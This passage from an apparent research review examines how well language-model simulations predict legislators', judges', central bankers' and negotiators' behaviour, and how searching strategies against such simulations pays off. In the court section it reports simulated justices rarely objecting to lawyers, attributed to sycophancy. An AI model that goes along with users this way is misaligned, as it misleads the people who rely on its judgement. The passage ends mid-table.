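| European Conservatives and Reformists | 0.592 | 0.536 | 0.283 |
| Identity and Democracy | 0.529 | 0.454 | 0.135 |

The high scores for the Socialists and Renew are weak evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because these groups nearly always voted in favour. Most of the errors for these groups involved members who voted against their own group, whom a lobbyist would especially want to identify in advance. For groups at the edges of the political spectrum, the simulation improved much more on always predicting "for", but it was still often wrong, sometimes about the position of a whole group. For Identity and Democracy, a baseline that used Llama instead of BERT to classify the speeches scored 0.568, which was higher than the simulation's score.

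The best simulation almost never predicted an abstention. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, predicted more of them, but only 13% of those predictions were correct, and it identified fewer than 10% of the real abstentions. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that many abstentions are strategic. A member whose national party disagrees with their European group may abstain to avoid offending either. The national party decides who stands at the next election and the group can help a member's career, but these incentives don't apply to a simulated member.

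National party was the strongest predictor. A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 with only a member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with the full list of facts. Giving the larger model a summary of the member's Wikipedia page instead of the list lowered its score slightly, to 0.779.

Leakage probably doesn't explain these results. Llama's training data officially end before the first of the 47 votes, and a model that had memorized how members voted should have done better with names alone. But the researchers could not verify that cutoff date, and the training data may include earlier votes on similar proposals.

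### Party loyalty or insensitivity to argument

Kreutner and colleagues then replaced each speech with a version that Llama had rewritten to take the opposite side, using only information from the original. Human reviewers checked one speech for each proposal and agreed that 43 of the 47 had changed sides. The score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. Both figures come from a version of the simulation without written reasoning, which is why the starting score is below 0.793.

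Party loyalty could explain this. According to the researchers, a group's policy experts usually set its position and other members adopt it. A simulated member who keeps the party's position after hearing the opposite speeches will often match the real vote, and may be behaving realistically.

The model may instead respond too little to arguments, in which case a lobbyist couldn't use it to choose between two of them.

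The overall score isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, partly because it can stay nearly the same while votes change. With the opposite speeches, the simulation went from producing too many votes in favour to producing slightly too many against. Members of the far-left and far-right groups changed their votes most, while the Socialists, Greens and Renew hardly changed theirs.

Loyalty alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. With no persona, Llama voted for 43 of the 47 proposals, which puts it close to the Socialists and Renew. Kreutner and colleagues think the model gives up a persona's position more easily when it differs from the model's own default. In the smaller Llama model, some simulated far-right members even switched from "against" to "for" when most of the speeches had become more negative. Because the model is bad at simulating far-right members, a lobbyist who rehearsed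 with it might wrongly conclude that they are unusually easy to persuade.

The speeches matter more when the prompt contains little else. In *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o predicted 83.85% of European Parliament votes correctly when it had the debate speeches. With only the debate topic and the member's gender, it was right about half the time. So a model can use a speech to predict how someone will vote, but neither study shows how a real member would have voted after hearing a different speech.

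### The US Congress

Legislators also take cues from one another. Li, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Political Actor Agent*, built this into a simulation of 432 members of the US House of Representatives. Each profile contained the member's background, constituency, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model assessed each bill by the member's own judgment, the constituents' wishes and the party leaders' position, then combined the three assessments.

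The simulated leaders voted first. They included the Speaker, the two party leaders, the chair of the relevant committee and members of caucuses with an interest in the bill. The other simulated legislators were then shown the leaders' predicted votes. With GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, this method predicted 91.8% of votes correctly. Without the leaders' votes, accuracy fell to 80.7%.

The best of five conventional prediction methods reached 86.5% accuracy when trained on 20% of the voting data and 91.7% when trained on 60%, almost the same as the simulation's 92.1%. The simulation is therefore most useful when there are few past votes to learn from, for example with a newly elected member. When Li and colleagues put all the available training votes into the simulation's profiles instead of a sample of 20, its accuracy declined as the record grew.

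To test for leakage, the researchers replaced legislators' names and bill numbers with random numbers, and accuracy fell by only one point, to 90.8%. When they swapped the names of legislators with opposing views, accuracy was 90.1%. The model was therefore relying on the profiles rather than on memorised information about each named person. But well-known bills might still have been identifiable from their content, and the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages from March 2024, after many of the votes had taken place.

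A bigger gap is that Li and colleagues don't report how often a member voted with the majority of their party, so it isn't clear how much of the 91.8% accuracy reflects anything beyond party. Removing the background facts, which included party, lowered accuracy to 82.9%.

*Simulating The U.S. Senate* (2024) modelled selected members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Experts rated how believable the simulated discussions were, which is a much weaker test than predicting votes.

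### Courts

Statistical models predicted the votes of US Supreme Court justices well before language models could imitate the justices. The model in *Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court of the United States* (2014) used only information from before each decision and correctly predicted 70.9% of justices' votes over six decades. *A Computational Analysis of Oral Argument in the Supreme Court* (2023) reports 73% accuracy for the 1998 to 2015 terms, using the words spoken at the hearings. Always predicting a win for the side that appealed is right about 60% of the time. A simulated justice would have to beat both this baseline and the older methods.

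The most thorough recent simulation of the justices predicts their questions instead of their votes. Lawyers prepare for a hearing with a moot court, in which colleagues play the judges. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could take that role, using transcripts from 62 cases the court heard in early 2024.

Five of the eight simulators raised some aspect of more than 60% of the legal issues that came up at the real hearing. Each simulator had 27 attempts per opening statement, three for each of the nine justices. The best simulator fully covered only 41% of the issues. Raising the issues is useful for preparation, but a model can do it without predicting which justice will ask what. Adding a description of the justice's philosophy and politics made no noticeable difference to how adversarial the questions were, although some models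 reproduced differences in tone between justices.

Human reviewers often found a simulated question more realistic than the real one. But even the best simulated justices objected less than 40% of the time when a lawyer broke the rules of courtroom behaviour. When a lawyer argued for the other side, the simulated justices objected less than 10% of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to go along with the user. A lawyer who rehearses with such a justice may wrongly conclude that a weak move is safe.

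### Central-bank committees

Central banks offer a better test of simulating a whole committee, because they announce a numerical decision several times a year. The Federal Open Market Committee sets the main US interest rate by a vote of up to twelve members. In *FOMC In Silico*, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate 218 of its meetings between February 2000 and June 2026.

Each simulated member received a biography and the economic data available at the time. Before every meeting, the software reset the interest rate and the committee's latest statement to the real ones so errors could not accumulate. The members discussed the economy, then said which rate they preferred. The chair proposed a rate and the members voted on it.

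The table compares the simulation with simpler forecasts. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, and "direction" means whether the committee raised, lowered or held the rate. The Taylor rule is a formula that calculates the rate from economic conditions such as inflation.

| Forecast | Average error, all meetings | Direction correct | Average error, 74 meetings with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
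| Full simulation | 8.3 basis points | 90.8% | 12.8 basis points |
| Same initial views, no discussion | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 |
| No change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 |

The simulation clearly beats the assumption that nothing will change. But none of these baselines uses market prices, which reflect investors' expectations and would be harder to beat.

A formula that combined the members' initial views forecast about as well as the simulated discussion, so most of the accuracy came from the economic data, the latest statement and the personas. Removing the discussion raised dissent by about 40%. But Kazinnik and Sinclair had set the threshold for dissent so that the simulated rate would match the historical one, so a realistic number of dissenters isn't evidence that the simulation is accurate. Their main tests also score whether the simulation predicted the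 committee's decision, not whether it identified who would dissent.

Leakage is a serious concern. When asked to recall past decisions with no economic data in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the correct rate change for 97.2% of meetings. The researchers argue that the simulation didn't use this memory, because its average error was 8.2 basis points for meetings before the training data ended in October 2023 and 9.1 for later meetings. Nine of the ten largest errors were also for meetings whose outcome the model could recall, including the emergency cut of March 2020.

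This is good evidence against simple copying, but the later period includes only 22 meetings. The results for direction are also less reassuring than those for average error. In the study's final period, which falls almost entirely after the training cutoff, the simulation got the direction right at 18 of 23 meetings (78%), compared with 92% for all earlier meetings. Leakage may not explain the difference, since some earlier periods were about as hard, but 78% is the safer guide to the simulation's accuracy at future meetings.

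Other simulations of the committee have less evidence behind them. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports 93.75% accuracy for meetings in 2023 and 2024, better than the earlier simulation *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024). The committee has eight regular meetings a year, so this is probably 15 correct predictions out of 16.

Kazinnik and Sinclair also used their simulation to study influence. In one experiment, a president wanted the rate to be a percentage point lower. When the president's pressure secretly changed only the chair's proposal, the other members voted it down, and the final rate was 3.80% instead of 3.81%. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' preferences changed and the rate fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

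The result depends on a rule that the researchers chose. If a majority rejected the chair's proposal, the committee adopted the median of the members' preferred rates, so winning over the chair might be pointless unless the other members agreed. On a board where rejecting a proposal means keeping the current policy, a chair could have much more power, because members might accept a proposal they dislike to avoid something worse. The simulated response to pressure also can't be checked against a real meeting.

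### Company boards

Simulations of company boards have had no comparable test. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026), GPT-4o played all five members of invented boards that decided by majority vote. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) also uses invented companies and leaves comparisons with human executives to future work. These studies can show how language models make business decisions, but not how a particular board would make them.

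A likely reason is that companies keep their board minutes private, so researchers have nothing to compare a simulation with. School boards are more open. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) trained language models on recordings of public meetings, including those of the seven-member school board of Albemarle County, Virginia. They also simulated an appeals court in Washington and a district council in New Zealand.

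The simulated conversations were convincing as meetings, but their individual speakers were hard to recognise. Reviewers who saw a real and a simulated excerpt side by side picked the real one only 45.5% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier trained to recognise the speakers matched the simulated remarks to the right person only 20% to 33% of the time.

The simulated boards also tended not to reach decisions. They attempted a vote in only 9% to 17% of the cases where one was appropriate without the extra training, and in 30% to 55% with it. Merrill and Srivastava did not test whether the simulated boards made the same decisions as the real ones, and they call for stronger tests of decisions. A user who judged such a simulation by reading the transcript would probably trust it far too much.

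### From seven forecasts to one decision

Suppose a company board has seven directors and decides by majority. A simulation forecasts each director's vote correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent. If it predicts a 7–0 approval, the proposal passes as long as at least four of the seven forecasts are right:

P(pass) = Σ C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.97, summed over k = 4, 5, 6, 7

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k directors out of seven. The simulation will often be wrong about someone, but it is rarely wrong about four people at once.

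Now suppose it predicts a 4–3 approval. One lost supporter is enough to defeat the proposal unless an expected opponent votes for it. If A is the number of the four expected supporters who vote yes, and B is the number of the three expected opponents who do, then

P(pass) = P(A + B ≥ 4) ≈ 0.63

The user has the same 80% accuracy for each director but is only a little better off than someone tossing a coin.

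Errors are unlikely to be independent, because one model makes all seven forecasts from much of the same information. If the auditors have privately warned the board about the company's debts, the simulation may be wrong about several directors because it lacks that information. The table shows, under three assumptions, how likely the board is to approve a proposal when the simulation predicts it will.

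| Predicted vote | Independent errors | All forecasts right or wrong together | Forecasts too favourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–0 | 97% | 80% | 87% |
| 6–1 | 92% | 80% | 75% |
| 5–2 | 81% | 80% | 56% |
| 4–3 | 63% | 80% | 30% |

If all seven forecasts are right or wrong together, they give no more certainty than one. This makes the 7–0 forecast less reliable but the 4–3 forecast more reliable, because a single isolated error can no longer change the 4–3 result.

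The last column assumes that an expected supporter votes yes 70% of the time and an expected opponent votes no 95% of the time. For the 4–3 forecast, the simulation still predicts about 81% of individual votes correctly on average, but the proposal now fails more often than it passes. This kind of error is plausible, since the best simulation of the European Parliament predicted too many votes in favour.

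The Supreme Court provides evidence that votes depend on one another. *Justice blocks and predictability of US Supreme Court votes* (2012) describes a method that predicts one justice's vote from the other justices' votes and the court's past record, without any information about the case. The method was more accurate than legal experts and than algorithms that used the case's content. Someone preparing for a hearing can't use it, because the other votes aren't known yet.

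The same paper notes that in the court's 2002 term, experts predicted the wrong outcome in as many as 34.7% of unanimous decisions. If each forecast of a vote were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, the experts would get a majority of the nine justices wrong only about 10% of the time. They probably made the same mistake about many justices at once, so a forecast of a unanimous vote can also be quite unreliable.

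Contested votes are still usually the hardest to forecast. They leave less room for error and tend to involve the directors whose views are least clear, so the simulation is probably less accurate on them than it is on average. If it is right about each director only 60% of the time, a proposal it predicts will pass 4–3 actually passes 53% of the time. Directors also have the most reason to bargain in private over these votes, and a chair may change the proposal or postpone the vote, so the simulation may be forecasting a vote on a proposal that the board never considers.

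A user could simulate only the one or two directors whose votes are in doubt, instead of the whole board. The forecast is then only as accurate as the simulation of those directors, and it leaves out what their colleagues will say to them before the vote.

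## Simulated negotiators and practice conversations

Simulating a negotiation is harder than forecasting a vote, which needs only one correct answer per member. Each reply in a negotiation depends on the ones before it, so a simulated supplier has to behave like the real one through ten or twenty exchanges.

### A rehearsal over many turns

Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to rehearse a price negotiation with a supplier. The prompt for the model playing the supplier contains a persona, the supplier's goals and its private information, such as the lowest price it would accept, say $85 per unit. The buyer's prompt contains the highest price the buyer would pay, say $105. Negotiators call the range between these limits the zone of possible agreement. The software adds each message to both prompts, so both sides have a record of the exchange, and stops when one side accepts an offer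 or walks away. A complete run is called a rollout. The manufacturer's negotiator can play the buyer herself, or she can study transcripts in which a second model plays the buyer.

The lowest price the supplier would accept may matter more than anything else in the simulated supplier's prompt, but the manufacturer doesn't know it. If the manufacturer guesses $85 and the true limit is $97, many rollouts will end in deals the real supplier would refuse.

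An early error also affects the rest of the conversation. Suppose the buyer opens at $80. The real supplier would stay at $110, but the simulated one drops to $104, so the buyer's next message responds to a concession the real supplier would not have made. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022), which describes Meta's game-playing program Cicero, points out that a language model imitates the style of its own earlier messages. A simulated supplier that has conceded once may likewise keep conceding.

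If the simulation makes the same choice as the real supplier with probability q at each turn, as long as the conversation has matched so far, then over T turns

P(every choice matches) = qᵀ

With q = 0.9 and ten turns, this is about 35%. Different conversations can end at the same price, so a rollout may still predict the final deal after getting a turn wrong, but it is then a poor guide to what the buyer should say during the negotiation.

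### How simulated negotiators differ from people

*Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) compared 248 disputes between people with simulated versions of the same dispute. A buyer and a seller argue over a sports jersey bought online for a sick nephew, and negotiate over a refund, an apology and the removal of a bad review. Four models each played both sides 250 times, with personalities and priorities drawn to match the mix among the human participants.

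The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, 53% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, while with Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost none did. The simulated disputes also tended to last longer than the human ones. By the researchers' measure, they contained about 1.6 times as much anger as the human ones with GPT-4.1 and 2.3 times as much with Claude. The human disputes varied much more in how anger rose and fell.

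Yet Claude came closest to people in its mix of tactics, such as appealing to shared interests or making threats. Someone who chose it for that reason would have rehearsed against an unusually angry counterpart that almost never walked away. In some disputes, the simulated parties also failed to pursue the issues their prompts ranked most important.

Simulated negotiators also make different opening offers and concessions than people do. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), people negotiating a sale opened near $230,000, the middle of the zone of possible agreement, and consistently settled there. All the simulated buyers opened at $225,000, the seller's minimum, and two of the models tended to settle at that price whichever side they played. People held firm for long stretches and then conceded sharply, but one simulated buyer conceded steadily and hardly held firm. Some simulated sellers revealed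 their minimum early, against their instructions. A buyer who rehearsed with such a seller would expect to pay about $5,000 less than people usually agreed on, and would get no practice at dealing with someone who hides their limit.

A simulation can match people's overall results without matching their behaviour. Qian, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people and several language models play the same trading games, with people playing against people and models against models. The two groups made similar total gains, but the models made cautious, generous offers that other models usually accepted, while people more often had their offers rejected. This shared tendency is hard to notice when models play both sides of a rehearsal, because the model receiving each offer is inclined to accept it.

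*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a tactic that probably works only on a model. A simulated buyer offered $350, and the simulated seller rejected this and asked for $375. The buyer then lowered its offer, when a human would normally have raised it, and still got a deal.

The evidence on emotion is harder to use because much of it comes from models negotiating with each other. In *Deal Me Maybe* (2026), simulated sellers lowered their prices almost three times as steeply for angry buyers as for happy ones, but the angry buyers almost never closed a deal. The experiment can't show whether a real seller would react the same way.

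According to the survey *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), models are generally fairer and more cooperative than people in strategic games, or closer to what game theory recommends. In one study it cites, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, compared with 37% for people. However, *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) cites a set of experiments in which models generally negotiated much as people do.

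### Agreeable counterparts and fading personas

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which is a drawback in a simulated opponent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) measured how much this can inflate success rates by comparing how often AI customer-service agents resolved requests from real and simulated customers. The agents succeeded 63.6% of the time with real customers and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant information, put up with the agents' mistakes and never became truly frustrated.

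A persona can also fade during a conversation, which researchers call persona drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews earlier work in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One proposed explanation is that the persona appears at the start of the prompt and influences the model less as the transcript grows, so the model returns to its default manner. A simulated director who starts out hostile may therefore soften after a few minutes regardless of what the presenter says, and the presenter may think her arguments caused the change.

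Training on real conversations makes simulated speakers somewhat more consistent. Merrill and Srivastava simulated public meetings and measured how much a classifier's ability to recognise the speakers changed between early and late turns. Training on meeting transcripts reduced the average change from 0.128 to 0.080, and some speakers became easier to recognise as the meeting went on.

Another remedy is to make the model assess the conversation before each reply. *Rehearsal* (2023) describes a program, built on GPT-4, that teaches people to resolve conflicts. The model identifies which tactic the user has tried and estimates how close the conflict is to a resolution, then replies. In a blind comparison, two of the program's designers ranked its replies against those of a plainly prompted GPT-4 and two partial versions of the method. On a scale where 1 means always ranked first, the full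 method and plain prompting scored about the same in the first three turns (0.58 and 0.60), but in the last three the full method scored 0.82 and plain prompting 0.29.

A short trial of a simulated opponent is a poor guide to how it will behave later. The plain model tended to give in even when the user had offered nothing, but a version that only estimated how close the conflict was to a resolution rarely gave way, however well the user argued.

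### Crisis war games

War games let researchers compare models with experts instead of ordinary volunteers. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts in 48 teams play a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Chinese militia boats confront an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, and each team advises the president. In the second of two moves, the team must respond after an American AI weapon misfires and causes Chinese casualties. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate whole teams, including the discussion among their members.

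The table shows how many of the 21 possible actions each model chose about as often as the experts did, meaning the difference was not statistically significant. It also shows how often a team acted aggressively in the second move, depending on what it did in the first.

| Team | Actions chosen about as often as by experts | Aggressive after an aggressive first move | Aggressive after a de-escalatory first move |
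|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 16 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 100% | 86% |

The oldest model matched the experts on the most actions, so a more capable model was not necessarily a better substitute for them. An expert team's second move also seems to have been easier to predict from its first than GPT-3.5's or GPT-4o's was, although the 65% figure is uncertain by about 14 points either way.

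Some important differences don't show up in the averages. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets automatically. When the researchers added the president's priorities to the briefing, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels.

The simulated discussions were the least realistic part. Players made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the prompt told them to, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive decisions, so these decisions depended partly on a setting the researchers had to choose.

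The researchers described every member of some teams as a strict pacifist and every member of others as an aggressive sociopath, and found no statistically significant difference in what the teams did. A user could have learned almost nothing from these simulations about how a particular general would act. The models are old, though, and one model wrote the lines for a whole team at once. Simulating each player separately might preserve more of the differences between them.

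Newer models have shown a different fault, an unwillingness to back down. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival leaders in a nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Real leaders sometimes back down, as Khrushchev did when he removed Soviet missiles from Cuba in 1962. Because models can be too accommodating over a price and too stubborn in a crisis, a user can't correct for both faults with one rule.

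### Cicero and planning against predicted moves

Cicero, a program Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, negotiated with people by predicting what they would do. In the game, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they send one another private messages, make promises they don't have to keep, and then all move at the same time.

Bakhtin and colleagues had records of 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with messages. From these they trained a model to imitate human players. Given the board and a conversation, it estimated the probability τ(a) that a player would make each possible move a. Pure imitation was unreliable, so Cicero adjusted these estimates by assuming that players also want to do well:

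predicted probability of a ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Here Q(a) is the move's expected value to the player, given what the others are likely to do, and λ sets how closely the prediction follows the human records. Suppose the imitation model gives England an 80% chance of retreating and a 20% chance of attacking, but attacking is worth one point more. The predicted chance of retreat is then 78% with λ = 10, 60% with λ = 1, and 7% with λ = 0.25. Since each player's best move depends on the others', the program repeated the calculation until the predictions settled.

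Cicero then chose the move with the highest expected value against these predictions, with a slight preference for moves that fitted what it had told the other players. A language model wrote candidate messages to match the plan. Cicero rehearsed each message by predicting how everyone would play after reading it, and discarded those that would leave it worse off.

Cicero's predictions changed with the conversation. In one example, it was playing France and had offered England a truce. If England accepted, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw its fleet, and pulled back its own. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted about a 90% chance that England would attack, and prepared to fight.

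Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an anonymous online league. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

However, Cicero's high scores don't show that it was good at influencing people. For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games in which people recorded their planned moves before negotiating. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move and had not already planned it. Cicero won 20 of these games, but by this measure 10.9% of its suggestions to people succeeded, compared with 21.1% of people's suggestions to one another.

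Cicero seems to have won mainly through better tactics. When copies of it played one another, the most useful kind of messaging gained them about 0.2 territories, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing as France instead of Russia gained them 2.8.

The players in these 24 games knew that a program was taking part, which may have made them harder to persuade. It may also have made them less honest. They reported that about 5% of their messages to Cicero were lies, compared with 2% of their messages to other people. Conversations between people and a known AI may therefore be a poor basis for predicting how people treat one another.

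Cicero's success at Diplomacy depended on conditions that a boardroom mostly lacks. Diplomacy has a fixed list of legal moves and a score that shows how well each player has done. A director can propose an amendment, delay a vote or call a friend, and nobody else knows exactly what an outcome is worth to her. Cicero also learned from more than a hundred thousand games played under the same rules, while a board may consider a particular kind of merger only once. It predicted how people in general would play from a given position, without needing to know what made one opponent unusual.

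An earlier program that learned only by playing against itself, without human records, was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did badly in games with several people, because it hadn't learned their norms and expectations. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that self-play will produce a strategy that works with people in games that involve cooperation.

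### Practice with a simulated counterpart

The trial of *Rehearsal* tested whether practice changes what people do in a conflict with a real person. Forty participants had up to 25 minutes to learn how to resolve conflicts. All had a short video and a written list of strategies, and a random half could also practise with the program, which played the other side in an argument and showed how that side might respond to different messages.

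Each participant then argued by chat for ten turns with a researcher who didn't know which participants had practised. The table shows how often, on average, participants used each tactic.

| Tactic | With simulated practice | Video and list only |
|---|---|---|
| Addressing the other side's interests | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Proposing a solution | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Threats and other uses of power | 1.0 | 2.9 |
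| Appeals to rights or rules | about 0 | 0.5 |

These differences are large, and the participants were dealing with a person. Scores on a quiz about the strategies did not differ significantly, so practice seems to have helped people apply what they had learned rather than remember it.

The trial was small, though, and tested people immediately after training. The researcher followed the same theory of conflict that the program taught, retaliating against threats and giving way after repeated cooperation. The results show that participants adopted the recommended tactics, but not that the tactics would win over a stubborn colleague a month later.

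In a larger trial, *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, Louie, Shah and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise for 20 minutes with a simulated patient, either alone or with AI feedback on their replies. Those who had feedback became better at asking questions and reflecting back what the patient had said. Those who practised alone did not improve at these skills and became less empathetic (d = −0.52).

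The likely reason is that the counsellors learned what the simulation rewarded. The simulated patients reacted sceptically to advice, and the counsellors gave inappropriate advice less often. But the patients responded in much the same way whether or not a counsellor showed empathy, so the counsellors gradually stopped showing it. Louie and colleagues had used simulated patients that other counsellors rated highly as training partners, so seeming realistic did not prevent this decline in empathy.

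The trial measured skills in conversations with another simulated patient and had no group without AI practice. It can't establish how the counsellors would treat a real patient, or whether either kind of practice is better than none.

An inaccurate simulation can still expose a weak argument, because the presenter can check the objections it raises. If a simulated director asks how a merger would withstand higher interest rates, the presenter can check the figures to see whether the plan accounts for them.

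The presenter can't check the simulated director's reactions in the same way. If the simulated director gives in whenever she mentions a rival bid, she may learn to rely on a line that wouldn't persuade the real one. Repeating the session would strengthen the habit, and an automated search over many rollouts could find such lines far faster than a person would.

Feedback from someone who knows the target may help catch these errors. Neither training trial compared practice against a model of a specific person with practice against a generic opponent, so the trials don't show whether Uber's "Dara AI" prepares staff better than an imaginary demanding executive would.

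## Searching for the best strategy against a simulation

A presenter rehearsing by hand may try five or ten openings on a simulated director, while a program can try ten thousand overnight and keep the one that scores best. How much better that opening works on the real director depends far more on how accurately the simulation ranks the openings than on how many the program tries.

### The search loop

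A language model proposes candidate strategies, for example fifty ways to open a request for a larger budget. The software runs each one against the simulated director, usually several times because her replies vary, and gives it a score, such as the share of rollouts in which she approved. It then passes the best candidates and their transcripts back to the model that proposed them, with an instruction to write variations for the next round. After twenty rounds of fifty, the search has tried 1,000 openings.

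Someone has to choose how to score each strategy. Approvals and final prices are easy to measure, but if the user wants to know whether the director left the meeting more sympathetic, another language model has to judge the transcripts, and its errors add to those of the simulation.

*AgentA/B* (2025) automates the middle of this loop for websites. It generates personas, splits the simulated users between two versions of a site, lets them browse, and analyses their behaviour. A person still supplies both versions, so completing the loop would require a model to write new ones in response to the results.

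### How much a search can gain

Suppose every candidate has a simulated score S and a real score T, which is how well it would do with the actual target. To keep the units simple, measure both in standard deviations from the average candidate. If S and T are jointly normal (they follow bell curves and their relationship is linear) with correlation r, then a candidate with simulated score s has an expected real score of

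E(T | S = s) = r × s

The search picks the candidate with the highest simulated score. If the N candidates are independent draws, that score is on average m(N), the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The real gain over a randomly chosen candidate is therefore

expected real gain = r × m(N)

| Candidates tried | m(N) | Real gain with r = 0.2 | Real gain with r = 0.6 |
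|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.77 | 2.31 |

Choosing the best of ten candidates using a simulation with r = 0.6 produces a larger gain than choosing the best of ten thousand using one with r = 0.2. The maximum score grows very slowly with the number of candidates, so going from ten to ten thousand multiplies the gain by only 2.5, while tripling r triples it.

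The practical value of the search also depends on how much the candidates' real effects differ. If the director's probability of approval varies between openings with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a gain of 0.77 standard deviations is about 4 points. If the fifty openings are rewordings of one idea, the standard deviation may be 1 point, and no search among them will raise the probability much.

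A random candidate is also a weak baseline, because people don't choose their opening for an important meeting at random. An experienced colleague who thinks of ten openings and ranks them with r = 0.5 gains 0.5 × 1.54 = 0.77, the same as a search through ten thousand with r = 0.2. The search may still help her by proposing an opening she hadn't thought of.

### Which correlation matters

In this formula, r is a correlation across different strategies for one target. The correlations from the survey tests, such as the 0.197 in the Columbia mega-study, are across different people who answered the same question. If two senators respond to the same arguments, a simulation can rank those arguments well without being able to tell the senators apart. A simulation could also tell the senators apart but rank the arguments badly. So a survey result of 0.2 doesn't mean that r is 0.2 here.

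To measure r for one person, researchers would have to try many strategies on that person, and each attempt would affect the next. Nobody seems to have done this for a decision of any consequence. The closest measurements treat an audience as the target rather than one person.

Upworthy, a news site, showed randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, asked two models to score the headlines in 188 of these tests, all chosen because one headline had clearly won. Each headline received thirty scores from a panel of ten demographic personas and thirty from a generic reader. With GPT-4.1, the average rank correlation with the real click rates was 0.11 for the panel and 0.37 for the generic reader. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the correlations were 0.10 and 0.37.

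By the formula, searching ten headlines with r = 0.37 gains 0.57 standard deviations, more than the 0.42 gained by searching ten thousand with r = 0.11. The personas therefore did harm here, although Maiorano tested only one panel. The archive also has a known fault in how it assigned readers during part of 2013 and early 2014. Without the tests from that period, the generic reader's advantage in rank correlation was still statistically clear for GPT-4.1 but not for Gemini.

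Information about an individual reader can help a great deal in predicting a different choice, which news article that reader will open. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, used a log of clicks to test whether a model could pick the article a reader had opened. Random picks would have been right 21.8% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 28.7% of the time without the reader's history and 38.1% with it. But the articles covered different subjects, and knowing that a director reads about football is easier than knowing which of two arguments for the same merger she would prefer.

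The nearest test with personal reactions to persuasive messages involved 301 young smokers. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) gave models seven of each smoker's ten ratings of messages about quitting and had them predict the other three. The best simulations predicted 45% to 49% of ratings exactly, depending on the question, while models without the person's earlier ratings reached at most 39%. Some of the improvement may come from learning that a person rates every message highly, which raises accuracy but doesn't help anyone choose a message for that person. The study's measures pool all participants, so they can't separate this effect from learning which messages each person prefers.

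### Why more copies don't remove a shared error

A user might hope to raise r by running each candidate thousands of times. This works only for the part of the error that changes from run to run. Suppose that

- the candidates' real effects have a standard deviation of 1,
- the simulation's mistakes about particular candidates, which are the same in every run, have a standard deviation of 2,
- and the random variation between runs has a standard deviation of 3.

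If these are independent and the software averages n runs of each candidate, then

r = 1 ÷ √(1² + 2² + 3²/n)

One run gives r = 1/√14 ≈ 0.27, and ten runs give 0.41. As n grows, the last term approaches zero and r approaches 1/√5 ≈ 0.45. More runs cannot raise r above that limit because they don't correct errors that every copy of the simulated director shares, such as a mistaken fondness for comparisons with competitors.

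A user with a fixed number of runs has to divide them between trying more candidates and scoring each one more accurately. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 runs under the same assumptions.

| Candidates | Runs of each | r | Expected real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
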